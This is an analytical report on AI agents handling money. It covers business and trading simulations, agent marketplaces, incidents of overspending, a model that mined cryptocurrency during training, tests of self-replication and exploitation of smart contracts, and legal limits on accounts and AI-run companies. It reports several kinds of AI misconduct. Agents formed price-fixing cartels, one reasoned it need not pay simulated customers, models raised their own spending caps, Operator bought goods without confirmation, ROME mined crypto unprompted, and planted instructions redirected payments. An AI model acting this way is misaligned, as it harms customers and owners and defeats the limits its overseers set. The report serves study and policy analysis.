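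Agents may not need to communicate to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but couldn't exchange messages, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war. Such pricing would be harder to prosecute than a cartel because there is no agreement between the firms.

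It is unclear how far the simulations predict behaviour with real money. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it didn't have to pay customers because they weren't real. An agent that thinks nobody will be hurt may behave worse than it would in a real shop. But when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest scheme, it seemed to do so mostly for fear of punishment. An agent like that might behave worse in a real shop if it thought nobody was watching.

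Anthropic and Andon Labs report no price-fixing in their real shops, but this is only slightly reassuring because Claudius and Luna had no rival agents to fix prices with. The false statements the agents made while handling real money mostly look like confusion. For a while Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it once promised to deliver orders in person. The agents' legal mistakes look like ignorance. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract locking in a January price for onions until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. Luna has scheduled staff without reliably following labour law, and Andon Labs has had to step in several times.

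It is also unclear whether dishonesty raises profits. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more money in its tests. But Fable 5, which started all the cartels, finished behind both of its rivals, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that it also beat Opus 4.7 with honest tactics, but relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's low profits are poor evidence that honesty reduces profits, since its mistakes, paying fraudsters and leaving the machine empty, had nothing to do with honesty.

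### Trading contests

A trading account is a simpler test than a shop because the agent has no stock or staff to manage. In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, a start-up called Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on the Hyperliquid exchange. The models received the same instructions and market data and traded without human approval for a little over two weeks.

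Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost heavily:

| Model | Approximate result on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,000. Two of them made money, but that isn't evidence of skill. If six people each bet on a coin flip, at least two would come out ahead about 89% of the time.

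The size of Qwen's gain is also weak evidence of skill. The models could use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money in the account. With five times leverage, a 4.5% rise in the price of bitcoin, which can happen in a day, produces a gain of about 22%, and a 4.5% fall produces an equally large loss. In a second season a few weeks later, the models traded American stocks. An experimental version of Grok made a profit, and most of the other models lost money. Grok 4 had been one of the worst performers in the first season. The versions differed, but an investor can learn very little from a ranking that changes this much between short contests.

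To distinguish skill from luck, Nof1 would need many more contests or much longer ones. Suppose an agent's true average return is 1% a month, and its monthly results typically vary by 10 percentage points either way. After a year, its average monthly result would still have a margin of error of nearly 6 points on either side, too wide to detect a 1% return. It would take over 30 years of monthly results to bring the margin down to 1 point, and the model would be obsolete within the first year.

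### Agents that bargained for 69 people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods, held in December 2025 among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and agreed prices over Slack, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

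The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Participants were still mostly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

The agents' trades couldn't increase the 69 employees' combined $6,900, because every dollar one employee received came from another. The trades helped by moving things to people who wanted them more.

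The experiment is more useful as a test of whether better agents take money from worse ones. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

Opus agents each completed about two more deals than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

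People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If the tea shop's agent paid an eighth too much for every chest of Assam, the shop's owner might not notice either, since each invoice would look reasonable.

This was still a friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered, and the sums were small. One agent made up a move to a new flat, presumably because it was imitating how people chat online. Nobody appears to have lost money over it, but an invented detail could matter in a real negotiation.

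### Whether stronger models win

If the best agents consistently took money from the rest, wealth could concentrate in the accounts of whoever ran them, even if agents as a group earned nothing. Project Deal partly supports this worry, but the other evidence is mixed.

In the Arena round of 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 (about 42% of the total), Opus 5 with about $7,000 (about 40%) and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had the best score when it ran a machine alone but came second against rivals. Fable 5 lost to two older models, and Opus 4.8 lost to the older Opus 4.7. In Alpha Arena, GPT-5 came last. A model's general ability or release date is therefore at best a rough guide to how well it will compete for money.

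Speed may matter more than ability in some markets. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 agents represented businesses such as restaurants. Many of the shopping agents accepted the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. A seller could exploit this by answering sooner, without using a better model.

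The models also differed in how easily they were fooled. When Microsoft's researchers had some businesses use fake credentials or planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but GPT-4o and some small open models could be made to send all their payments to those businesses. A weak agent may therefore lose more money to fraud than to skilful bargaining. However, its owner can see a fraudulent payment in the accounts, whereas the Haiku users had no such way to see their losses.

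### What rate of growth the evidence supports

The results with a known starting sum or percentage are so far apart that it makes little sense to average them:

| Case | Starting sum | Length | Change | Help or costs outside the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Not published | About a month | Nearly −20% | Human restocking and setup |
| Wall Street Journal machine | $1,000 | A few weeks | Bankrupt | Human restocking |
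| Andon Market (Luna) | $100,000 | Five months | About −40% | Probably some wages, rent or AI costs |
| Alpha Arena, first season, all six accounts | $60,000 | About two weeks | About −28% | Computing |
| Vending-Bench 2 (Opus 5) | $500, simulated | One simulated year | +2,136% | No real customers or suppliers |

The second phase of Project Vend was profitable in most weeks, but its rate of return can't be calculated without a starting sum or a full account of costs.

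Opus 5 gained about $29 a day on average over the simulated year. Its total gain equals about 30% a month if compounded, but one vending machine can't keep growing its owner's money at that rate, because it can sell only so many drinks however much the owner has in the bank. If Opus 5 earned the same amount in a second year, its balance would grow 96%, from $11,182 to about $21,900, and in a third year it would grow 49%. To keep up the first year's growth rate, the agent would have to open new machines in new places, and Vending-Bench 2 doesn't test whether it can.

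Computing costs could also change the result. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, lists a charge of $100 for every million tokens an agent writes. If that is right, the simulated balances already include some computing costs, whereas Luna's losses might not include its AI bill. An owner can cut this cost by using a cheaper model, but the agent might then bargain worse, as Haiku did.

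So the published results with real money don't support any positive growth rate. Luna's $100,000 would have grown to about $128,000 in five months at 5% a month, one of the rates used earlier to illustrate compounding. Instead, it shrank by roughly 10% a month.

That could change quickly. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and the best score on Vending-Bench 2 roughly doubled between late 2025 and July 2026. Published results may also give a skewed picture. A company that tests AI has good reason to publish an entertaining failure, while a trader whose agent makes steady money has reason to keep quiet, because other traders would copy it. People who sell trading agents, on the other hand, advertise their winners. Neither group has published audited accounts of an agent that paid all its own costs and made a profit for a year.

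## Whether agents take or spend more than they were allowed

In 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that carried out tasks in a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It bought some without asking him. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Fowler recounts that he had logged Operator in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which also let it use the credit cards he had saved there.

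Operator found eggs for $5.99, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It moved on to Instacart, another delivery service, and ordered a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Delivery, fees and a tip added $18.24. Fowler learned about the $31.43 purchase from his credit card app.

An agent can overspend for several reasons. Suppose the tea shop's agent spends $900 that it shouldn't have. It may have mistakenly ordered 20 kilograms instead of two. It may have read "never run out of Assam" too loosely, as permission to buy a year's supply. A fraudster may have tricked it with a fake invoice. Or it may have rented a server so that it could keep running if the owner switched it off.

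The shop loses $900 in every case, but only the rented server would support the argument that agents gather resources for their own purposes. The reason for the loss also matters because better agents should make fewer plain errors, while an agent that wanted to keep itself running would become more dangerous as it became more capable.

### Buying when asked to look

Operator probably bought the eggs because it interpreted its instructions loosely. Fowler had asked it to find eggs, and it seems to have treated buying them as the next step. He had also said it could add more eggs to the basket on the first site to check the final price, which may have made the difference between finding and buying a little less clear.

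Operator also got the total wrong, reporting it as $19.68. That is just under the first site's $20 minimum, so it may have mistaken this for the cheaper option. It gained nothing from the purchase and didn't hide it.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had mistakenly failed to follow its safeguards, which required it to get the user's confirmation before buying anything. The company was looking into why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so Fowler was probably not the only customer affected. The safeguard worked only if the agent recognized that it needed permission. A card with a $25 limit would have blocked the order regardless of how Operator interpreted the request.

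Even an explicit limit may not hold if the agent can change it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run when asked only to pay invoices.

This is more serious than the egg purchase because a spending cap makes clear what the owner allows, while Fowler's request left some room for interpretation. Still, the models were trying to finish a job their user had given them, so the result is evidence that they put the task ahead of the limit, not that they wanted money. The price-fixing in business simulations is similar, since those agents were told to make a profit and pursued it by means that most owners would have forbidden.

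### A tip of 52 million tokens

The clearest case of simple error is Lobstar Wilde, a crypto agent that sent somebody a fortune instead of a small tip. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* relays an explanation by the agent's creator, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI.

In February 2026, Pash gave the agent a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a joke cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave 5% of the tokens to the agent's wallet. The agent began sending small amounts to people who asked for help on the social network X. One man wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment.

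According to Pash, the accident happened as follows:

1. The agent's software crashed before it could save the latest part of its memory.
2. Pash restarted it. It still had its personality files and long-term notes, but it had forgotten that it already owned about 52 million of the joke tokens.
3. It bought a small number of tokens to send to the man, then checked its balance.
4. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed that it had just bought them all, and sent him everything.

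SolanaFloor thinks the agent meant to send about $300, which fits its earlier tips, although the agent said $4. The man may well have been joking about his uncle, in which case he did manipulate the agent into tipping him. But he asked for only 4 SOL, so manipulation doesn't explain the other 99.9% of the payment.

SolanaFloor valued the lost tokens at about $441,000, and ForkLog, another crypto news site, valued them at about $250,000. The man reportedly got only about $40,000 when he sold them within fifteen minutes, probably because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once. The $40,000 figure is the most useful for judging how much power an agent has, because it is closest to what the agent could have spent.

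Some traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt. It did attract attention, and the agent earned fees when people traded the token. By the end of the weekend its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, six times what Pash had put in. This is poor evidence that agents can make money by trading, since much of the gain came from strangers' enthusiasm for a joke. The gain was also within the agent's mandate, because Pash had asked for $1 million.

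Pash had deliberately put little emphasis on guardrails, and advised other developers to shape an agent's personality instead of telling it what not to do. A limit on each payment would probably have prevented the accident. But a limit in dollars would have required a price for a token that was only a few days old, so a limit on the number of tokens might have been more reliable.

The gift from strangers also increased the amount the agent could lose. Anyone who knows the address of a crypto wallet can usually send tokens to it, so an owner who puts in $50,000 can't assume that this is the most his agent can lose.

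### Payments that outsiders induce

Strangers can also talk an agent into giving them money, or plant instructions in text that it reads. Wall Street Journal reporters talked a vending machine agent into giving away its stock. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, such as Microsoft's market, in which some shopping agents sent all their payments to dishonest businesses.

Mao and colleagues trace 12 ways in which a fault in one part of a financial agent can cause damage in another. For example, planted text might mislead the language model into sending a payment that the payment system would accept as valid. They describe three of the 12 as more speculative because fewer published works directly support them. Researchers therefore have a fairly complete list of possible failures, but much less evidence about how often they happen.

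They also cite a claim that agents on a platform called Virtuals had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow (where a third party holds the money until the seller delivers) or other verification. Nobody has audited the figure, and it measures how much money was exposed to fraud, not how much was stolen.

It can be hard to tell a manipulated agent from one with aims of its own. If a criminal gained control of the tea shop's agent and told it to move $50 a week into a hidden wallet, the agent would seem to the owner to be saving up. She would need to find out who held the wallet's keys. The American banks that found agents inside customers' accounts in October 2026 had a similar problem.

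### A model that mined cryptocurrency

ROME, an Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency during its training, is the best candidate for an agent that gathered resources for itself. Its developers describe the incident first-hand in *Let It Flow* (2025). They were using reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks, for which it could use tools and run code.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious activity from servers being used to train an AI model, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the developers checked their own records, they found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. They saw in the logs that the model had started the actions that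 triggered the alerts.

Some of the graphics chips meant for training the model had been mining cryptocurrency instead. The model's instructions didn't mention mining, and its tasks didn't require it.

This is fairly good evidence that a model can start a money-making activity without anyone suggesting it. The developers had detailed logs and little reason to invent such an embarrassing story. However, no outsider appears to have confirmed it, and the developers' account includes no estimate of how much the model mined.

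It is much harder to say why the model did this. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. But mining didn't help with the assigned tasks, so it was instrumental in Bostrom's sense only if the model had some other use for the coins. The developers describe no attempt to spend them.

It would help to know who held the key to the address that received the coins. If the model copied a mining program that already contained a stranger's address, the stranger got the coins. The model might then have been imitating something in its training data, which included code from about a million public repositories.

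If the model had created a wallet, kept the key and returned to the wallet in later runs, that would look much more like saving. This seems less likely, because the training system could reset each practice environment, which would normally erase a key stored there. The alerts could also have kept returning because the model had picked up a habit by accident.

The episode supports the idea that agents may acquire resources without being asked, but not that they do it to keep themselves running. It also exposes a gap in payment controls. A spending cap would have had no effect, because the model already had access to valuable chips and didn't need to buy anything. A balance cap would have applied only if somebody knew about the wallet. The firewall caught the mining because it monitored the servers' traffic instead of their spending. The developers then created training examples in which an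 agent handles risky situations safely.

### What agents can do when told to

Researchers have better evidence about what agents can do than about what they do unprompted. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. The tasks in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. The tasks, all in simplified settings, include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

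The report gives scores for 11 of AISI's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. The leading models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. These scores are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

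The 60% success rate is for separate tasks, and the chance of completing the whole process could be lower or higher. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it could try each stage three times, and each try had the same independent chance, that would rise to about 77%. But an agent that fails because it lacks a skill will probably keep failing, and repeated failures might attract attention. When AISI wrote the report, it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

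AISI also warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously. In the tests, obtaining money is part of the model's assigned task, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would exceed its mandate to get it.

A low score could understate a model's ability if the model deliberately did badly. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for reasoning about underperforming, and found none. AISI accepts that models might underperform deliberately in ways the monitor can't detect.

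Anthropic has tested whether agents can get money more directly, by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and send crypto. Researchers in a fellowship project built a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They tested agents on it in simulation. Because the models' training data might describe some of these attacks, the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits worth $4.6 million.

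Anthropic describes this sum as a lower bound on the economic harm such abilities could enable. But it is a poor estimate of what an agent could earn, because every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that someone had already exploited. An agent looking for money would have to search through many contracts with no flaw it could use.

A second experiment came closer to that situation. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 made $3,694 in simulated revenue and cost about $3,476 to run, leaving a profit of about $218, or roughly 6% of its costs.

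Even this small profit matters, because it would make an agent self-funding. The profit is also sensitive to the price of computing, and would have been nearly $2,000 if GPT-5 had cost half as much to run and found the same flaws. But a real thief would face obstacles that the simulation left out, such as competition from other thieves and the difficulty of spending stolen crypto. And as in AISI's tests, the researchers told the agents to find exploits, so the results don't show that an agent would steal to fund itself.

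### How often, and how much

The main cases outside simulations and controlled tests involve very different sums:

| Case | Amount | Most likely cause | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs | $31.43 | Loose reading, plus an error about the price | The seller and the delivery service |
| Lobstar Wilde's tip | About $40,000 when resold; up to $441,000 on paper | Plain error | A stranger |
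| The newsroom vending machine | Up to its $1,000 starting sum, plus any takings | Manipulation | The reporters |
| ROME's mining | Not published | Unclear | Unknown |

These cases can't show how often agents overreach, because public reports don't include how many payments agents make or how many go wrong. The cases that become public are also unusual. Operator's customer was a newspaper columnist, Lobstar Wilde announced its mistake on social media, and ROME's developers chose to publish theirs. A shop owner whose agent overpays by $12 may not notice, and probably wouldn't make it public if she did.

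Overspending could be rare for each owner and still common overall. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a month and one in 1,000 goes beyond what its owner allowed. The owner would see this about once every four years. But if 50,000 shops used such agents, there would be 1,000 unauthorised purchases a month. At $31 each, they would cost the shops $31,000 a month, which is small compared with the amount spent on all million purchases.

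Agents also have more opportunities to make costly mistakes. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI systems by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents transfer assets or trade, rather than just read and analyse data.

None of the cases shows an agent saving up resources for later use. Operator and the vending machine gave money or goods away. Lobstar Wilde had a large balance, but its owner had told it to build one, and it accidentally sent much of the money to a stranger. ROME comes closest because it produced coins that nobody had asked for, but there is no evidence that it kept them or had a plan for them.

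This absence is somewhat reassuring, but many agents have had little chance to save. An agent that shops for eggs has no use for money after buying them, and an agent that forgets its wallet balance after a crash would struggle to keep a secret reserve. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, is a better test. Its reported failures involved prices and staff schedules, not money set aside for itself. But Luna is only one agent in one shop, where people could overrule it, and a well-hidden reserve would be the hardest kind of overreach for them to find.

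## Whether limits survive multiple accounts, shell companies and tax havens

An agent with 200 accounts, each capped at $5,000, can hold $1 million without exceeding any of the caps. A $5,000 cap on the agent's total would prevent this, as long as whoever enforces it knows that all 200 accounts belong to the same agent.

Splitting money among accounts doesn't create more money. The agent that sold tea online and saved $50 a day would need about 55 years to fill 200 accounts. So splitting is mostly a concern with agents that already earn a lot, or with owners who have money to hide and want software to manage the accounts.

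Suppose an agent with a $5,000 cap has 200 accounts, and a regulator links 90% of them. The 180 linked accounts can hold $5,000 in total, but the other 20 can hold $5,000 each, so the agent can hold $105,000, or 21 times the cap. With 2,000 accounts and the same 90% linked, it could hold just over $1 million. How well an aggregate cap works therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts as well as how well regulators can link them.

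On the other hand, an agent with more accounts is easier to catch. Suppose each hidden account has a 2% chance of attracting a bank's attention in a given year, and investigators who find one can trace the rest. An agent with 20 hidden accounts has about a 67% chance of getting through the year undetected. With 200, its chance is under 2%. Investigators could often trace the rest, because an agent making a large purchase would probably have to combine its money first, and those transfers would link the accounts.

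### How commodity markets add up accounts

American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in futures markets for decades. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as soybeans, on a later date at a price fixed now. A trader who held enough of these contracts could distort the price, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many one trader may hold. These "position limits" would be useless if traders could get around them by opening more accounts.

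The CFTC adds up the positions in all accounts where a trader controls the trading or owns at least 10%. People who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one trader. Brokers have to report large positions and identify who owns and controls the accounts.

The Hunt family of Texas tested these rules in 1977. The limit for soybeans was 3 million bushels, but several relatives and a family company together held more than 20 million. They claimed to be trading separately. In 1979 a federal appeals court agreed with the CFTC that they had acted together. The court relied largely on circumstantial evidence about how they had traded and who had financed the purchases.

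This precedent is encouraging because it shows that courts can infer common control without a confession. But money is harder to count than futures, because it is just as useful in an account the regulator doesn't know about. Futures contracts trade on supervised exchanges, and a trader can't corner the soybean market by buying other assets elsewhere.

Common control is also harder to define for agents. Suppose 50,000 shops each own an agent that runs on the same model. No shop controls another shop's agent, so a cap on each owner would count the agents separately. Yet the model's developer could change how all of them behaved with one update. The CFTC lets some investors count accounts separately if different people run them independently, which makes sense because human traders often disagree. Copies of one model might all make the same decision without communicating. The best approach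 is probably to apply the cap to each owner and also have developers report the total that agents running on their models control.

### A company with no human member

Companies make accounts harder to add up, because an account in a company's name doesn't show who controls the company. Shell companies, which have no real business of their own and exist to hold assets or accounts, are usually attractive for this reason. Courts can sometimes look past a company to whoever is behind it, but this is harder when nobody is. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan points out that existing rules can make a company's creator liable for what the company does, as long as some connection between them remains.

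American corporations must have human directors, but the owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an LLC could be left with no members while its agreement still bound it to act on a program's decisions. Nobody would then have the authority to overrule the program.

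The argument depends on whether an LLC's operating agreement can override one rule. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act lists provisions that an operating agreement can't change, including a court's power to dissolve a company for fraud, illegality or oppression. Fagan notes that the 90-day rule isn't on the list. The argument is that legislators would have included it if they had wanted to make it compulsory.

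Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the idea much further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such companies would do best in crime, where it helps most to have no human to punish. A company would also give a program a legal identity, so it could trade without anyone knowing it was a program. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, and a company can easily move to a state or country with looser rules.

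Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), disputing his reading of the LLC statutes and doubting that courts would accept it. Legislators presumably wrote the 90-day rule to give heirs time to step in after a company's last member died. A judge could reasonably refuse to treat this grace period as permission to operate without members indefinitely. Fagan is also unsure whether such a company would be lawful after the 90 days. A legislature could settle the question with one sentence making the rule compulsory.

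Recent bills give some support to Scherer's side against LoPucki's prediction of a race to the loosest rules. Delaware and Argentina are both trying to attract AI businesses, but Delaware's draft law on AI-managed companies still requires a member, and Argentina's bill requires a human representative. Delaware's member could be another company, though, so it might still be hard to find a human behind the company.

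But LoPucki's point about governments' ignorance doesn't depend on Bayern being right, because an unlawful company can hold money until somebody notices it is unlawful.

### Who the beneficial owner is when an AI runs the company

To find the person behind a company, banks and governments look for its beneficial owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, defines this as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, asks who that person would be if an AI ran the company. It distinguishes four cases:

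| Who registers the company | Who controls it | Who the beneficial owner is |
|---|---|---|
| A person, under a false identity made with AI | The same person | That person, if anyone can find them |
| A person who uses AI to automate registration | The same person | That person |
| A person or company | An AI | Unclear |
| An AI | The AI | Perhaps nobody |

Only the last two rows describe new situations. If a company's software buys gold whenever the price falls below a set level, whoever chose that rule still controls the company. But if the software makes decisions that even its developers can't predict, a founder who only pays for it may have no real influence over what the company does. The law could still name her because she owns the company. In the last row, someone might have told an AI to make money, and the AI might have set up companies on its own initiative. That person might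 own no part of the companies and not know they exist.

Under FATF's standards, if a bank can't find anyone who owns or controls a company, it identifies the senior manager instead. But a company managed by an AI may not have one.

The Tax Justice Network would extend the definition of a beneficial owner to people who benefit from a company. Colombia already does this, for example by counting the right to receive dividends. The change would catch an owner who gave up a company on paper but kept spending its profits. It would also give courts a person to hold liable for harm the company caused.

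However, a benefit test works least well when an agent is accumulating money, because if the company reinvests everything and pays nobody, no person has benefited yet. The proposal assumes that people will keep trying to take the gains for themselves, which is probably true of most companies that AI runs today. Its wording is also too broad, since "any human" who benefits financially would include the tea supplier and the cleaner. A workable rule would have to cover only people who receive money without giving fair value in return.

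### Foundations without shareholders

Some lawful companies already have no owners in the usual sense. Ta (2025), in *Fintech 2025*, a guide to financial technology law, recommends the Cayman Islands foundation company as a legal structure for an AI. Such a company needs no shareholders, can adapt its governance to the AI's decisions, and can sign contracts, deal with banks and hold assets.

Ta works for a law firm that contributed the guide's chapter on the Cayman Islands, and lists "tax mitigation and asset protection" among the advantages. The article is therefore good evidence that lawyers market this structure for AI, but weak evidence of how a court would treat it. Cayman law also requires a foundation company to have directors and a locally licensed secretary, so there would still be humans for the authorities to question, even if none of them profited from the company.

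Deciding whose cap should apply to the foundation's money is harder. Dearnaley faced much the same problem with a charity whose founders leave every decision to its AI systems. One answer is to give the foundation its own cap and count every company it controls towards that cap. But if the founder can set up ten foundations, somebody has to decide whether he still controls them.

### Agents whose owner has died or vanished

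If the tea shop's owner died, her heirs would inherit the shop and the money in the agent's wallet. The agent might go on ordering tea for months if its server bills were still paid from the shop's bank account. In many places, banks must eventually hand abandoned accounts over to the state, but an account with weekly payments to suppliers may not look abandoned.

Ownership is also unclear when one agent creates another. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. He warns that people would then disown their agents to avoid tax while still using their services. If $10,000 earns 10% a year, it grows to about $45,800 in 20 years when the owner pays America's 21% corporate tax on the profits, but to about $67,300 when an agent holds it and pays no tax.

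Fagan thinks ordinary property law can deal with most of this. Under a doctrine called accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of the thing it came from. A calf belongs to the cow's owner, and interest belongs to the owner of the deposit. By the same reasoning, if the tea agent created a sub-agent, the sub-agent and anything it earned would belong to the shop.

If nobody can trace an agent to an owner, Fagan would treat it more like a wild animal, which belongs to whoever captures it first. An agent on a company's private server would go to that company, while one on a cloud provider's machines would go to the first person to gain access to its decrypted code. The new owner would take on its taxes and liabilities. If an agent was dangerous or worth less than the cost of capturing it, the government could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no advantage in making the state the automatic owner,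 because it would still have to capture the agent and, without rivals, would have less reason to hurry.

The danger is that people would break into agents that only looked ownerless. The tea shop's heirs could lose $60,000 to a stranger before they found the wallet. Fagan acknowledges that computer-crime laws now forbid this kind of access and would have to change. A safer version would require public notice and a waiting period, as the law often does for lost property, and let only licensed firms attempt a capture.

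His rules would give each agent an owner who could pay tax and be sued, but they wouldn't stop the agent's money from growing. A finder who captured a profitable agent would have good reason to keep it running.

### A named human for every company

Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, proposes in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that every company have at least one human accountable for it. That human would have to prove their identity in person, for instance at a police station or a bank. The check would be repeated whenever the company changed hands, because otherwise an agent could buy a company that a human had already registered.

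Knobel adds that countries could require the person to live there, or require a licensed professional, who would risk losing their licence, to confirm that the person exists. He would also suspend online registration until officials can reliably tell real videos from fake ones. This would be a bigger change in countries such as Estonia, where a founder can register a company online in under two hours.

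Complying with the rule would take the tea shop's owner perhaps a morning. The rule would rule out Bayern's company with no members, and it would deal with circular ownership, in which two companies own each other and no human appears in the records.

The rule would fail most often because of nominees, people who lend their names to companies for a fee. Knobel recognises that an agent could hire one remotely, though at least one human would then be involved. Personal liability would put off most people, but somebody with no assets has little to lose by signing. One nominee might also sign for 500 companies. Officials could catch this by counting the companies each person has signed for, and could set a maximum.

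### Ownership registers

A register of beneficial owners would make it easier to link companies to the same person. The Tax Justice Network supports such registers, but Knobel reports in ACAMS Today that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the network's 2025 Financial Secrecy Index had public ones. A closed register can still help the police and tax officials, but a foreign supplier can't use it to find out whether a human owns or controls its customer. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a new federal register.

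Registers also rely heavily on information that companies supply, and AI makes a false passport or certificate cheaper to produce. To apply the benefit test, the Tax Justice Network suggests collecting details of companies' assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. Enforcing an aggregate cap would require much the same information. But the register would then contain the finances of every small business in the country just to find a few agents with hidden accounts. To reduce the intrusion, the government could ask only agent-run companies for these details, though it would then depend on companies to admit that an agent runs them.

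### Limits on agent-run companies in tax havens

Knobel also warns in ACAMS Today that tax havens in need of money might recognise agents as "artificial persons" or let them register companies directly. He wants international bodies to prevent countries from allowing this. If LoPucki is right about competition between governments, an international agreement against it won't last, because the first country to break it will attract the business.

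However, large countries have forced havens to change before. In their essay on wealth after AI, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel give the example of a 2010 American law. It threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they didn't report their American customers. Switzerland gave up its long-standing banking secrecy as a result. The United States or the European Union could make a similar threat against banks that serve companies with no named human.

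This threat would probably work for now, because a haven depends on large markets more than they depend on it. An agent-run company registered on a small island would still have to sell to customers and rent servers elsewhere. The threat fails if the large countries are unwilling to make it. Delaware and Argentina are themselves considering allowing AI-run companies, so it would be awkward for the United States or Argentina to punish an island for going slightly further.

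Trammell and Patel also expect tax havens to become harder to punish if AI can eventually do all human work. Havens have small economies today partly because they have few workers. If machines did the work, a haven that attracted enough investment might outgrow the countries trying to sanction it.

### Checks where crypto meets the banks

Holding crypto doesn't require a company or a bank account, so a register of companies would miss much of it. According to Marino and Juels, the main places where somebody can still exert control are custodial wallets, stablecoin issuers, and the exchanges and cash machines that convert crypto into ordinary money.

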